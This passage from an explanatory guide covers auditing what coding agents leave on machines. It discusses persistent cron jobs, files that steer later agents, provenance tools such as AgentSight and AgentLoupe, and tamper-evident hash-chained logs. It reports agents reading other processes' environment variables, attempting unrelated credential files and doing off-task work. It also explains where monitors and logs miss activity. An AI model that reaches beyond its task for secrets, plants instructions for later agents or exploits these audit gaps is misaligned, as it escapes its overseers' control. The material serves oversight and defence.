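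Matching fingerprints show only that two values are equal. The value may still be a key that the provider has revoked, or one with far more access than the job needs. When fingerprints differ, the auditor still doesn't know which value is right. If the team replaced the token last month, for example, the build server's fingerprint should differ from an older baseline. If the team uses a secret store, its version history can show which value is current.

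Hashing a secret also requires reading it, and an agent is a poor choice for this. If Claude Code reads a `.env` file, the contents go to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs (eve.gd, 2026). Such files may well contain live keys, since small custom services often have no test mode (eve.gd, 2026). A person can instead run the comparison script and give the agent only the variable names and the results.

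### Files that steer later agents

Some files change what the next agent does. `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` hold instructions that agents read when they work on a project. Files such as `.mcp.json` list the outside tool servers an agent can use. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* defines hooks as custom commands that run before or after tool executions, so a hook can run a program that the model did not call. Claude Code also reads skills, rules and an automatic memory, according to Anthropic's documentation index.

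Suppose the agent that set up the nightly refresh also added a line to `CLAUDE.md` telling agents to restart the helper whenever the dataset looks out of date. The diff would contain only a harmless-looking English sentence. Months later, that line might lead an agent working on something else to log in to the cloud machine and restart a process. Edits to `CLAUDE.md` don't take effect in the session that makes them, so the original transcript would contain the edit but not its consequences.

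Anthropic advises users who correct Claude to have it update `CLAUDE.md`, so an agent's edit to one of these files isn't suspicious in itself. Reviewers need to check what the new instruction would make an agent do.

An auditor will see only some of an agent's configuration files in a pull request. Claude Code's shared project settings normally go into the repository, but personal settings for the project usually don't, and settings that apply to all of a user's projects are in the home directory. The auditor has to compare the files outside the repository on the machine itself.

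Two settings are worth checking early because they affect where an agent's records are and whether they still exist. OpenAI's *Environment variables* explains that `CODEX_HOME` changes where Codex keeps its settings, logs and sessions, so an empty `~/.codex` folder doesn't prove that nobody used Codex. In Claude Code, `cleanupPeriodDays` controls how long transcripts stay on the machine. The default was 30 days in August 2025.

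Companies can also collect this information from many machines at once. StepSecurity's *IDE & AI Agents* documents a commercial inventory of the agents, plugins, tool servers and skills on each developer's computer. The inventory hashes each skill (a package of instructions and sometimes scripts) to show which computers have different versions. It also lists the tool or plugin that registered each tool server, which helps because one plugin can install skills, hooks and tool servers together. But knowing which plugin registered a server doesn't show whether a person or an agent installed the plugin.

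#### A scan of 2,204 pull requests

In the second half of 2026, a developer named Jinhyuk published figures on how often agents change files of this kind. The figures come from a scan of 2,204 merged pull requests that Devin, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor had opened in public repositories. The scan read the pull requests through GitHub's API and used fixed rules and no language model.

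None of the 2,204 pull requests described the agent's intended changes in a form that software could check. Of the 349 that touched automated build workflows or package lists, 12.9% gave a workflow more permissions and 17.5% added unpinned actions, which are other people's build steps that the project refers to without specifying an exact version. The scan also found that 3.9% of pull requests edited files that steer later agents.

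The post doesn't make clear whether the 3.9% is a share of the 349 or of all 2,204. It is probably a share of the 2,204, because 86 out of 2,204 rounds to 3.9% and no whole number out of 349 does.

Jinhyuk has a free tool to promote, MergeWarden, which checks pull requests for exactly these things. The zero is weak evidence against the agents, because no format for declaring a change's scope is widely used, and pull requests by people would probably score about the same. The post has no human comparison group and doesn't explain how the pull requests were chosen. Jinhyuk also writes that most of the changes are probably fine.

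The idea behind the tool is still useful for an audit. The tool adds a block to the pull request that lists what the agent should change, then compares the list with the files that did change. According to its description on Socket, a site that lists software packages, this comparison can't show whether the code is correct. The comparison also can't detect a change to `~/.zshrc`, because that file is never part of the pull request.

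### What an agent reads while it works

An auditor may also need to find out which settings and secrets an agent had access to. A transcript covers the model's tool calls, but the harness opens many files on its own. Tracing system calls reveals more of this activity, because programs use these calls to ask the operating system to open a file or start another program.

*Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex* describes a test in which the security company grith compared the system calls of two agents in March 2026. Claude Code 2.1.72 and Codex 0.113.0 each had to add input validation to the same small web service on the same machine. grith used strace, a standard Linux tool, to record the files, programs and network connections that each agent and its child processes opened.

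Claude Code opened 2,779 different files and Codex opened 303. Most of the files Claude Code opened were its own plugins, settings and components, so the totals are a poor measure of risk. More surprisingly, Claude Code tried to open the initial environment variables of 752 processes. It succeeded for all 256 that belonged to the user, including the browser, Slack and a database client. Codex didn't try to open any process's environment variables. A second Claude Code run gave almost the same numbers.

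The trace is good evidence that Claude Code opened these files, but grith's explanation is flawed and the reason for the scan is unknown. A process automatically receives its parent's variables when it starts, so searching `/proc` wasn't, as grith claims, the only way on Linux for Claude Code to find the variables of the shell that launched it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code also runs `~/.zshrc` or its equivalent when a session begins, contrary to the article's claim that it doesn't run startup scripts. The test didn't record what the program read from the files after opening them, and it doesn't show that any of the values reached the model or left the machine.

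grith sells a product that monitors agents at this level, so it benefits from alarming results. Its own later work also undercuts the idea that Codex is the careful one. grith's *Wait* describes a session in which Codex, while fixing a network bug, tried to open credential files in unrelated projects. The monitoring tool held at least one of those requests for approval, and Codex never read the file.

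A newer comparison, grith's *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, ran Claude Code 2.1.250 and Codex 0.149.1 five times each, asking them only to reply "ok". The median session started four processes for Claude Code and 111 for Codex. Seven of Codex's processes were login shells, which run the user's profile scripts. If one of those scripts exports a key, it may put the key back after Codex's filter on secret variables has removed it. The article doesn't report whether the newer Claude Code still scans other processes' environments.

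The first analysis of this test selected events by time, so it wrongly attributed another session's network lookups to the agent under test. Before publication, grith noticed the error and selected events by session identifier instead. A person comparing before-and-after snapshots of a busy machine can easily make the same mistake.

### Managing agent configuration as a whole

Prompts, tool settings and models depend on one another, which a flat list of names and values doesn't show. Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, proposes recording them together. ACM treats each agent, prompt, tool, model and policy as a separate item. Changing an item creates a new revision and leaves the old one unchanged. A baseline lists the exact revision of every item in a release. Records of a run link to those revisions but can't alter them, so an auditor could tell which prompt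 and tool settings were in use during the run.

ACM also records which items depend on which, and uses these records to work out what a change affects. It starts a list with the changed item, then adds each item that depends on it if the rule for that kind of dependency passes the effect along. It repeats this for the newly added items until there are no more to add. The process always ends because the number of items is finite and none are removed from the list.

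Quessadda-Vial tested a prototype with 27 controlled scenarios on LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three programming frameworks for building agents. All 27 gave the expected results on all three. Those expected results came from the ACM model itself, so the tests show that the software implements the model, but not that the model helps auditors.

Nine further cases covered small, medium and large changes to a configuration with 11 items. The changes affected between two and five items, and ACM cut the number of elements left to inspect by 61.5% to 84.6%. The paper presents this as a reduction in elements, not in the time a person spends inspecting them. In a separate 13-item example, checking only direct dependencies found six of the nine affected items, while ACM found all nine.

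Nobody has yet tested ACM on a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, or at industrial scale. The paper's example items don't include shell startup files or cron entries. A team could add them, but would have to record their dependencies. In the nightly refresh, the agent wrote the cloud machine's address separately into `~/.zshrc` and the cron entry. Unless someone has recorded that both copies refer to the same machine, ACM can't show that replacing the machine affects them both.

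## How can a background script or scheduled job be traced to the agent that made it?

A baseline comparison can show that something on a machine has changed, but not who or what changed it. In the nightly refresh, the colleague has found a cron entry on the build server and a helper process on the cloud machine, both under the departed engineer's account, `sam`. Linux keeps several records that could connect the two to an agent run, but none has a field for "agent", so the colleague has to infer the connection from other evidence.

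### What an administrator can list

On most Linux systems, a program named systemd starts and supervises services, which are programs meant to keep running. It also has timers, which do much the same job as cron entries. An administrator can list all of these with a few commands:

| Item | Command | Whose name it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | `ps -eo pid,ppid,user,lstart,args` | The account each process runs under |
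| One user's cron entries | `crontab -l -u sam` | The account that owns the table |
| System-wide cron entries | `cat /etc/crontab /etc/cron.d/*` | The account each job runs under |
| Delayed one-off jobs | `atq` | The account that queued the job |
| Timers | `systemctl list-timers --all` | None |
| Services | `systemctl list-units --type=service` | None, though a service's definition can name an account |

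Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because each user has a separate cron table and can also have their own timers, which appear only when someone runs `systemctl --user list-timers` under that account. Tasks in an agent vendor's cloud don't appear on the machine.

Even a complete list gives an account name at best, and here the agent and the engineer shared one.

The colleague can learn more by comparing the system log with the agent transcripts. On many systems, the `crontab` program logs the account and the time when someone replaces a table. If the log shows that sam's table changed at 14:04, the colleague can look for a transcript that covers that minute and search it for `refresh.sh`. A match on both the time and the text of the entry is fairly convincing. This is probably the best method for a team that set up nothing in advance, but it fails if the server has deleted the log or the transcript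 was lost with the laptop.

Behaviour alone may not identify an agent, because other programs can also keep contacting a remote service and starting shells. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't a language model. They ran a test five times on a Windows workstation, using 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs, although it caught an intermittent agent in only about one scan in three.

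Such a detector would be little help with the nightly refresh, because `refresh.sh` never contacts a model and no agent is involved once the original one has finished.

### How a process loses its parent

Every Linux process has a number, its PID, and a parent, normally the process that started it. If Claude Code starts a shell and the shell starts a test run, `ps` can show the whole chain while all three are running. This chain, called the process lineage, is good evidence of which agent started a process while that agent is working.

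It breaks when a parent exits before its child. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, the orphaned child then gets a new parent, the nearest living ancestor that has registered as a "subreaper". If there isn't one, the new parent is process 1, usually systemd. From then on, the system reports the new parent's number. The helper on the cloud machine would lose its parent like this:

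1. The agent logs in over SSH, and the SSH server starts a shell.
2. The shell starts the helper in the background. The helper's parent is the shell.
3. The agent's SSH command ends and the shell exits.
4. `ps` now shows process 1 as the helper's parent, as it does for a web server that an administrator installed years ago.

The agent was never in this process tree because it ran on the laptop. The cron job's parent, by contrast, is still running and correctly recorded, but that parent is cron, which starts every user's scheduled jobs, so it doesn't identify who created this one.

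The task numbers and process IDs (PIDs) in a transcript don't reliably identify a running program. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that a task number can refer to a wrapper around a program instead of the program itself. The harness can then report that a task has stopped while the program keeps running. Linux also reuses PIDs, so a PID in a month-old transcript may now belong to an unrelated process. The start time in the `ps` output helps rule that out.

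### Keeping related processes together

A control group is a named set of processes whose combined resource use Linux can limit and measure. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in its parent's group. A process stays in its group even after its parent exits, so the group is better evidence of where a background process came from than its chain of parent processes.

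Systemd already uses control groups to track services and user sessions, according to the Linux man-pages' *cgroups(7)*. If the helper is process 4127, the colleague can run:

`cat /proc/4127/cgroup`

The output might be `0::/user.slice/user-1000.slice/session-42.scope`, which connects the helper to login session 42. If the login records still exist, they can show when that session began and which address it came from, but not whether sam or an agent opened it.

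A team can remove that doubt by starting each agent run in a group of its own, for example with:

`systemd-run --user --scope --unit=agent-run-17 claude`

Any program the agent starts directly on that machine then begins in `agent-run-17`. Each group has a file named `cgroup.events`, whose `populated` field is 1 while any process in the group or its subgroups is alive. If the field is still 1 after the engineer closes the agent, at least one of those processes is still running.

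Control groups help trace only some of the state an agent leaves behind. If the agent has cron, systemd or a container service start a program, that service is the parent, and the new process starts outside the agent's group. A user with the right permissions can also move a process to another group. A group contains only live processes, so it might help with a job while it runs between two and three in the morning, but it would be empty at noon. For the nightly refresh, a separate group on the cloud machine would have helped trace the helper, but no group would have worked for the cron job.

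### Why the login ID doesn't separate an agent from its user

Linux's audit system keeps a login ID that seems well suited to attribution. Grubb (2006), in *audit_setloginuid(3)*, describes it as a record of which account someone logged in with. Child processes inherit this ID, and it is separate from the ordinary user ID, which controls permissions and can change during a session.

Grubb (2023), in *pam_loginuid(8)*, says that programs through which people or jobs enter the system, including the SSH server, cron and `at`, should set the login ID. Programs for switching accounts, such as `sudo` and `su`, should not change it. In an example from the blog post *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016), the user matty (number 1000) runs `sudo -i` and becomes root, the administrator (number 0). The login ID is still 1000, so the audit log can show which person was acting as root.

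The Linux kernel documentation describes two files for reading these values, `/proc/PID/loginuid` and `/proc/PID/sessionid`. The kernel assigns a new session number at each login. On the build server, the values could look like this:

| Process | User ID | Login ID | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's own shell, over SSH | sam | sam | 41 |
| The agent's `crontab` command, over SSH | sam | sam | 42 |
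| A command the agent runs with `sudo` | root | sam | 42 |
| `refresh.sh` at 2 a.m. | sam | sam | 57 |

The login ID is correct in every row, but it doesn't distinguish the agent from the engineer, because the agent logged in as sam. The session number is slightly more useful because it groups everything from the agent's SSH login. But it doesn't connect that login to the job that runs at 2 a.m., because the job gets a new session number each night. On the laptop, the session number doesn't separate the agent's activity from sam's, since an agent started from sam's terminal normally shares a session with sam's other programs.

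If the agent has its own account, audit events can record both that account and the person who started the agent. When sam starts it with `sudo -u agent`, the user ID becomes `agent` but the login ID remains sam's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends credentials with separate identifiers for the person and the agent in online services, where logs often don't distinguish an agent's request from its user's. On Linux, though, the account name would still not show which of the agent's hundred runs installed the cron entry, or why.

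### Tracing backward through files and processes

All of these methods depend on information the system still has at the time of the audit. A log that records events as they happen can keep a parent process's ID even after the parent has exited.

In 2003, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan built BackTracker, which used such a log to investigate break-ins. It recorded which processes started other processes, and which files each one read and wrote. These records form what researchers now call a provenance graph. Its points are processes, files and network connections, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first could have affected the second.

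BackTracker starts from something suspicious and reads the log from the latest event to the earliest. Whenever an event could have affected something already in the graph, early enough to matter, it adds the source of that event. Here is a simplified log for the nightly refresh:

| Time | Event on the build server |
|---|---|
| 14:03 | The SSH server starts a shell |
| 14:04 | The shell starts `crontab` |
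| 14:04 | `crontab` writes sam's cron table |
| 14:05 | Cron reads the table |
| 02:00 | Cron starts `refresh.sh` |
| 02:07 | `refresh.sh` writes the dataset |
| 02:30 | A backup program reads the dataset |

Suppose the dataset is wrong. The backup at 02:30 only read it, so BackTracker would ignore that event. The write at 02:07 adds `refresh.sh` to the graph, and the event at 02:00 adds cron. The read at 14:05 adds the cron table, and the events before it add `crontab`, the shell and the SSH server. The trace leads from the dataset back to a login twelve hours earlier, even though most of the processes involved have exited.

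In one 24-hour test, BackTracker's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from one altered file reduced this to 5,281 objects, and filtering out common sources of noise left 24. One source of noise was the shell's command history file. The shell reads this file when it starts and writes to it when it exits, so every shell appears to depend on all the earlier ones. On a busy workload, logging slowed the machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes a day.

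The noise has a simple cause, which researchers call dependency explosion. Suppose a process reads 200 files and then writes 50. The log doesn't show which inputs influenced which outputs, so an auditor has to allow for every combination:

200 × 50 = 10,000 possible links

If each of the 50 output files came from two inputs, only 100 of those links are real. A process that later reads any one of these files still appears to depend on all 200 inputs.

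This kind of log works poorly for coding agents because they open so many files, as grith's trace of Claude Code showed. The log can't rule out that a file the agent wrote near the end of a run depended on nearly all of them.

Researchers are still working on backward tracing after more than twenty years. *Minos* (2026), for example, uses four cooperating AI agents to decide which events in a provenance graph to follow, and tests them on 14 attack scenarios from five public datasets.

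### Watching an agent from inside the kernel

Newer systems often collect events with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. An administrator attaches an eBPF program to a type of event, such as a process starting or a file opening. Before loading it, the kernel checks that the program will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. The program then runs each time the event occurs and can pass a record to software outside the kernel for analysis.

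*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs each agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. Because this recording happens below the harness, it can cover what a script does after it starts, even though the transcript shows only the command that started it.

The researchers ran Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times each. In 18% of the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they found activity unrelated to the task. But AgentSpy stops recording when the run ends, so it would not record the nightly job.

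Like the security logs at OpenAI, a record of system calls doesn't show why anything happened. Two systems, AgentSight and AgentLoupe, are meant to add the reason.

### How AgentSight joins requests to actions

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the text that passes between an agent and its model with the events that follow on the machine. Encryption hides this text from a network monitor, so AgentSight reads it inside the agent's process.

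1. An eBPF program watches the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. It copies each prompt before encryption and each reply after decryption.
2. Another eBPF program watches processes starting, files opening and network connections.
3. A filter in the kernel follows the agent's process tree and discards events from everything else.
4. Ordinary software joins the model's replies to the remaining events, using the three signals described below.
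5. A separate language model reads the joined record and writes an explanation of anything suspicious.

The first signal in step 4 is process lineage, which shows whether the agent or one of its descendants performed the action. The second is timing: AgentSight checks whether the action followed a reply within a window 100 to 500 milliseconds long. Third, it compares the action's arguments, such as file names, web addresses and commands, with those in the reply. If the model's reply contains `crontab new-table.txt` and a descendant of the agent runs that command 40 milliseconds later, all three signals match.

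The evidence is weaker in other cases. A test suite may open a file whose name never appeared in the model's output, two minutes after the command that started the suite, so that only the lineage connects the file to the command. If two subagents issue commands within the same half-second, the time window can't separate them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, doesn't count one event following another as a link, because closeness in time doesn't establish that one depended on the other. AgentSight uses time as one signal among several, which is more defensible than using it alone.

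Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

AgentSight's average overhead was 2.9%. In one case study, it merged 521 events into 37, which a person could read in a few minutes, but this doesn't show that the 37 were linked to the right replies. The paper says the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but it doesn't report how many links were correct or incorrect.

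### How AgentLoupe labels files

AgentSight's filter and time window both fail for a job that runs hours later under cron. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives whatever the agent touches a lasting label that identifies the model exchange.

AgentLoupe also reads the agent's traffic with eBPF. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it gives that exchange a number, say 812, and labels the part of the agent that sent it. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

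- A new process inherits its parent's label.
- When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label.
- When another process opens or runs that file, that process gets the label.
- Network connections can carry a label from a sending process to a receiving one.

AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file's inode, the file system's internal record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it. Every event AgentLoupe records includes the label, so an auditor can collect all the events marked 812 without guessing from times or names.

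These rules could easily cause dependency explosion, since labels spread with every read and write. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt. If the agent already has an older label from a file, AgentLoupe records a link between the two labels instead of merging them. It also does not replace a newer label with an older one, and it lets users set expiry times and exclude noisy files.

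Bao and colleagues ran Claude Code on three similar tasks, five times each, and measured AgentSight on the same machine:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | AgentLoupe without spreading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Compiling source code | 1.7% | 7.7% | −0.1% |

The −0.1% gives some idea of how much the timings vary by chance, since watching the agent didn't make compilation faster. The slowdown from labelling is clearest for compilation, which involves many files and little waiting for a model. An engineer probably wouldn't notice eight extra seconds on a hundred-second task, but 7.7% might matter on a build server that compiles code all day.

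The evidence that AgentLoupe makes the right connections comes from two case studies. In one, it traced a program that a scheduler started later back to the model exchange that produced the program. In the other, it linked two separate agent sessions through a file that the first wrote and the second read. The paper argues that AgentSight couldn't make either connection, which is plausible because AgentSight's filter excludes processes outside the agent's tree. The paper leaves a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

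Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones, and those rates matter more to an auditor than its overhead.

### The nightly script in both systems

Suppose for now that the agent ran on the build server itself, and that the team had installed both systems there beforehand.

| Step | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the engineer's request to the model | Records the text | Records the text and assigns label 812 |
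| The agent writes `refresh.sh` | Joins the write to the model's reply | Puts 812 on the script |
| The agent installs the cron entry | Joins the command to the model's reply | Puts 812 on the cron table |
| The agent exits | Has no more processes to follow | Keeps 812 on both files |
| Cron runs the script at 2 a.m. | Discards the events, because cron isn't a descendant of the agent | Gives 812 to the new process |
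| The script writes the dataset | Discards the event | Puts 812 on the dataset |

With AgentLoupe, the colleague could start from the dataset, look up 812 and read the engineer's request. With AgentSight, the colleague would have to search the earlier records for `refresh.sh` or `crontab`, as in the manual method, but with a more complete record of what the agent's commands did.

The labels could also mislead. A cron table is a single file, so the label covers the whole table, not just the line the agent added. If sam already had five entries there, the label wouldn't distinguish them from the agent's. And if a person later edits `refresh.sh` on the server, their text editor picks up label 812 when it opens the file and passes it to the new version. An auditor who trusts the label would then blame the agent for any mistake the person made.

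Cron itself could cause a worse problem because it runs continuously, reads everyone's tables and starts everyone's jobs. Under the rules as the paper describes them, cron could pick up 812 from sam's table and pass it to jobs unrelated to the refresh. AgentLoupe's exclusion list and expiry times might prevent some of this mislabeling, but an expiry time short enough to reduce it could also remove the label from a job meant to run for months.

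Restarts can also make long-lived jobs hard to trace. Agent-Warden, the system from Cui and colleagues, also labels processes and files, but doesn't read prompts. It reproduced every expected link in 30 runs of one controlled test with each of its two storage methods, on two kinds of processor, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%. Its file labels exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts, and can disappear earlier if memory runs short. Cui and colleagues suggest storing them with the files on disk, which would add some overhead. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in the kernel's memory, and Bao and colleagues don't report testing it across a restart. If the build server restarted for a software update, the old events would still be in AgentLoupe's database, but that night's run of `refresh.sh` would probably have no label.

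In the actual nightly refresh, the label would never have reached the build server, because the agent ran on the laptop and the label exists only in the laptop's kernel. AgentLoupe on the build server would record an SSH login, a new cron entry and a job at 2 a.m., but it would have no model exchange to connect them to.

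## How can records from several machines be joined and trusted?

The nightly refresh uses three machines, each with its own records. The laptop has the transcript, the build server has a cron table and a system log, and the cloud machine has a helper process and a list of logins. To combine these records, the colleague has to work out which entries belong to the same agent run and the order of events. They also need some reason to believe that nobody, including the agent, has changed the records since.

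### Which part can record what

*A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides an agent system into three parts: an inference server that runs the model, a scaffold server that runs the harness, and an execution server that runs the agent's commands. Redwood expects even AI companies that are fairly careless about security to put these parts on separate computers. The main exception is a small setup, such as a personal agent whose harness and commands run on the same laptop.

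The nightly refresh is somewhere in between:

| Part | Where it runs | What it can record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's data centre | The text it received and its replies |
| Harness | The laptop | The engineer's request, tool calls, approvals and returned output |
| Machines that run commands | The laptop, the build server and the cloud machine | Logins, processes, and changes to files and cron tables |

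No single record covers the whole task. The harness's record stops when the session ends, and the build server's record lacks the engineer's request because the server never received it. The provider's record can show that the model generated a command to add a cron entry, but not that the harness ran it.

Redwood Research warns that "the machine that the AI agent is running on" could mean any of the three. A request for "the agent's logs" is ambiguous in the same way, so an auditor should ask for each part's records separately.

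### Passing an identifier from machine to machine

The most reliable way to match entries in different logs is to give them shared identifiers, one for the agent run and another for the individual tool call.

Web services already do this. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a header called `traceparent` that one service sends to the next with each request:

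`00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6e8a17c42d9e60b5f1-3fa94c1be2d07788-01`

The header contains, in order, a version number, a long identifier for the trace (the whole set of related steps), an identifier for the step that sent the request, and flags. Each service keeps the trace identifier, replaces the step identifier with its own and passes the header on. Anyone who searches the logs for the trace identifier can find every step and see which one led to which.

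OpenTelemetry, the log format that Codex can export, uses the same identifiers. Its conventions for generative AI add standard field names for model and tool calls, including fields for the agent, the conversation and the individual tool call. The conversation field can link the traces from a long session, since a harness may start a new trace for each prompt.

All this depends on every program passing the identifier along. Much of the nightly refresh runs through programs that don't:

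| Handover | Why the identifier gets lost | How a team can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | SSH passes on only the environment variables that both machines allow | Put it in the command or the login credential |
| Cron entry | Cron gives each job a small environment of its own | Write it into the entry |
| Batch queue | The job may start with a minimal environment | Pass it explicitly when submitting the job |
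| Shared service | The service may log only its own account, or combine several callers' requests | Have it log the caller's identifier with each request |

Good security practice can cause a batch job to lose its trace identifier. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs that can also submit jobs to batch queues. Two common queueing systems copy the submitting user's environment into the job by default, including any keys in it. To prevent this, NovaFabric now submits jobs from a minimal environment, which would also drop a trace identifier unless someone passes it separately.

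For the nightly refresh, the agent could have written the identifier into the cron entry:

`0 2 * * * AGENT_RUN=run-17 DATA_HOST=10.0.0.12 /srv/refresh.sh`

If `refresh.sh` then logs the value of `AGENT_RUN`, the colleague can connect each night's output to the run that scheduled it. Each nightly run should also have its own identifier, because otherwise a month of separate runs would look like one long task.

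### Why shared credentials prevent attribution

An identifier in a command doesn't prove where the command came from, because anyone who can log in as sam can write `run-17` in a cron entry. A login credential is stronger evidence, but only if nobody else uses it.

Suppose that sam, a deployment script and three agents all use the same SSH key. The build server can confirm that the key was valid, but not which of the five used it. Joining more logs doesn't help if they all contain the same account name. NovaFabric's audit log had a similar problem because it exported actions taken with a shared token as if a named user had performed them. It now marks them as coming from a shared token.

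SSH certificates can separate the sources. A certificate is a login key that a trusted signer has approved, usually for a limited time. This command creates one for a single agent run:

`ssh-keygen -s team_ca -I agent-run-17 -n sam -V +1h agent_key.pub`

The certificate lets the agent log in as sam for an hour, and the server's login log includes `agent-run-17`. The team must configure its servers to trust the signing key, `team_ca`, and must keep that key away from the agent. The agent also must not have access to sam's ordinary key, or it could log in without the certificate.

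Standards for agent identity are less advanced. In February, the US standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Its subject is how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for November 10 on next steps. A concept paper proposes a project, so it doesn't yet give auditors a standard to check a product against.

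The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a more specific draft. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines the draft's seven required audit fields, which include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields might show that the agent ran a command on the build server, but not that the command scheduled `refresh.sh`.

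### Three logs and a slow clock

Suppose that the harness had given each remote command a call number and that each server had written this number to its log. The build server's clock was five seconds slow that day, and the cloud machine's was one second fast. If the colleague sorts the entries by their recorded times, the result is:

| Recorded time | Log | Entry | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:50 | Laptop | Agent sends the command that starts the helper | c1 |
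| 14:03:52 | Cloud machine | Helper starts | c1 |
| 14:03:53 | Laptop | Command returns | c1 |
| 14:04:02 | Build server | Sam's cron table changes | c2 |
| 14:04:06 | Laptop | Agent sends the command that installs the cron entry | c2 |
| 14:04:08 | Laptop | Command returns | c2 |

Without the last column, the cron table seems to change four seconds before the agent sends its command, so the colleague could reasonably conclude that sam had installed the entry by hand and the agent had then repeated the work.

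An auditor can correct this with the call number. The table change and the agent's command both belong to call c2, and a command can't take effect before the agent sends it, so the change must have happened between 14:04:06 and 14:04:08 by the laptop's clock.

The same three times show roughly how far apart the clocks were. Let δ be the number of seconds to add to the build server's time to get the laptop's time:

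time sent ≤ server time + δ ≤ time returned

14:04:06 ≤ 14:04:02 + δ ≤ 14:04:08

So δ is between 4 and 6 seconds. The colleague can apply this correction to other entries that the build server wrote around the same time, even if they have no call number. But the correction can't determine the order of two unrelated events on different machines if they happened within a second or two of each other.

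Servers normally correct their clocks over the network and stay within a fraction of a second of the right time, so a five-second gap suggests that one machine had stopped correcting its clock. The colleague can check a server's clock today, but that won't show how accurate it was a month ago. Time zone errors are larger and easier to spot because the times differ by whole hours.

The order of events can also determine whether an agent had permission. Zhao gives a teaching example in which a person must approve certain emails before an agent sends them. The authorisation server logs an approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock was five seconds slow, the approval came a second after the delivery. The agent's log entry includes the approval's number. If the entry is genuine, this suggests that the approval came first.

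For another email in the example, the agent's log has no identifier, and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour. Zhao's method labels this email "undecidable", which seems right because a missing approval record doesn't show that nobody approved the email.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Even a well-joined set of logs is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it. A hash chain makes many edits detectable. Each entry includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the new event together with the previous entry's hash:

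hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new event, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. For the build server, the chain might look like this:

| Entry | Event | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `agent-run-17` logs in as sam | `a41c…` |
| 2 | Sam's cron table changes | `5d90…` |
| 3 | `agent-run-17` logs out | `e27b…` |

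If someone changes entry 2, its contents no longer produce the hash `5d90…`. If they replace that hash too, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash was calculated from the old one. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every hash from entry 2 onward.

Storing and checking the records doesn't require special software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that uses a text file with one event per line. A checking function recalculates the hashes from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match.

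In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured which changes a chain can detect. They made each kind of change at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. They then added two protections, one that calculates a combined hash for each batch of 100 events and one that publishes these hashes on a public blockchain.

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | With batch hashes | With published hashes |
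|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The figures are 90% because the chain missed changes at one position in ten, the last entry in the log, which has no later entry to expose them. A random error would rarely fall there, but someone trying to hide what they had just done would change that entry first.

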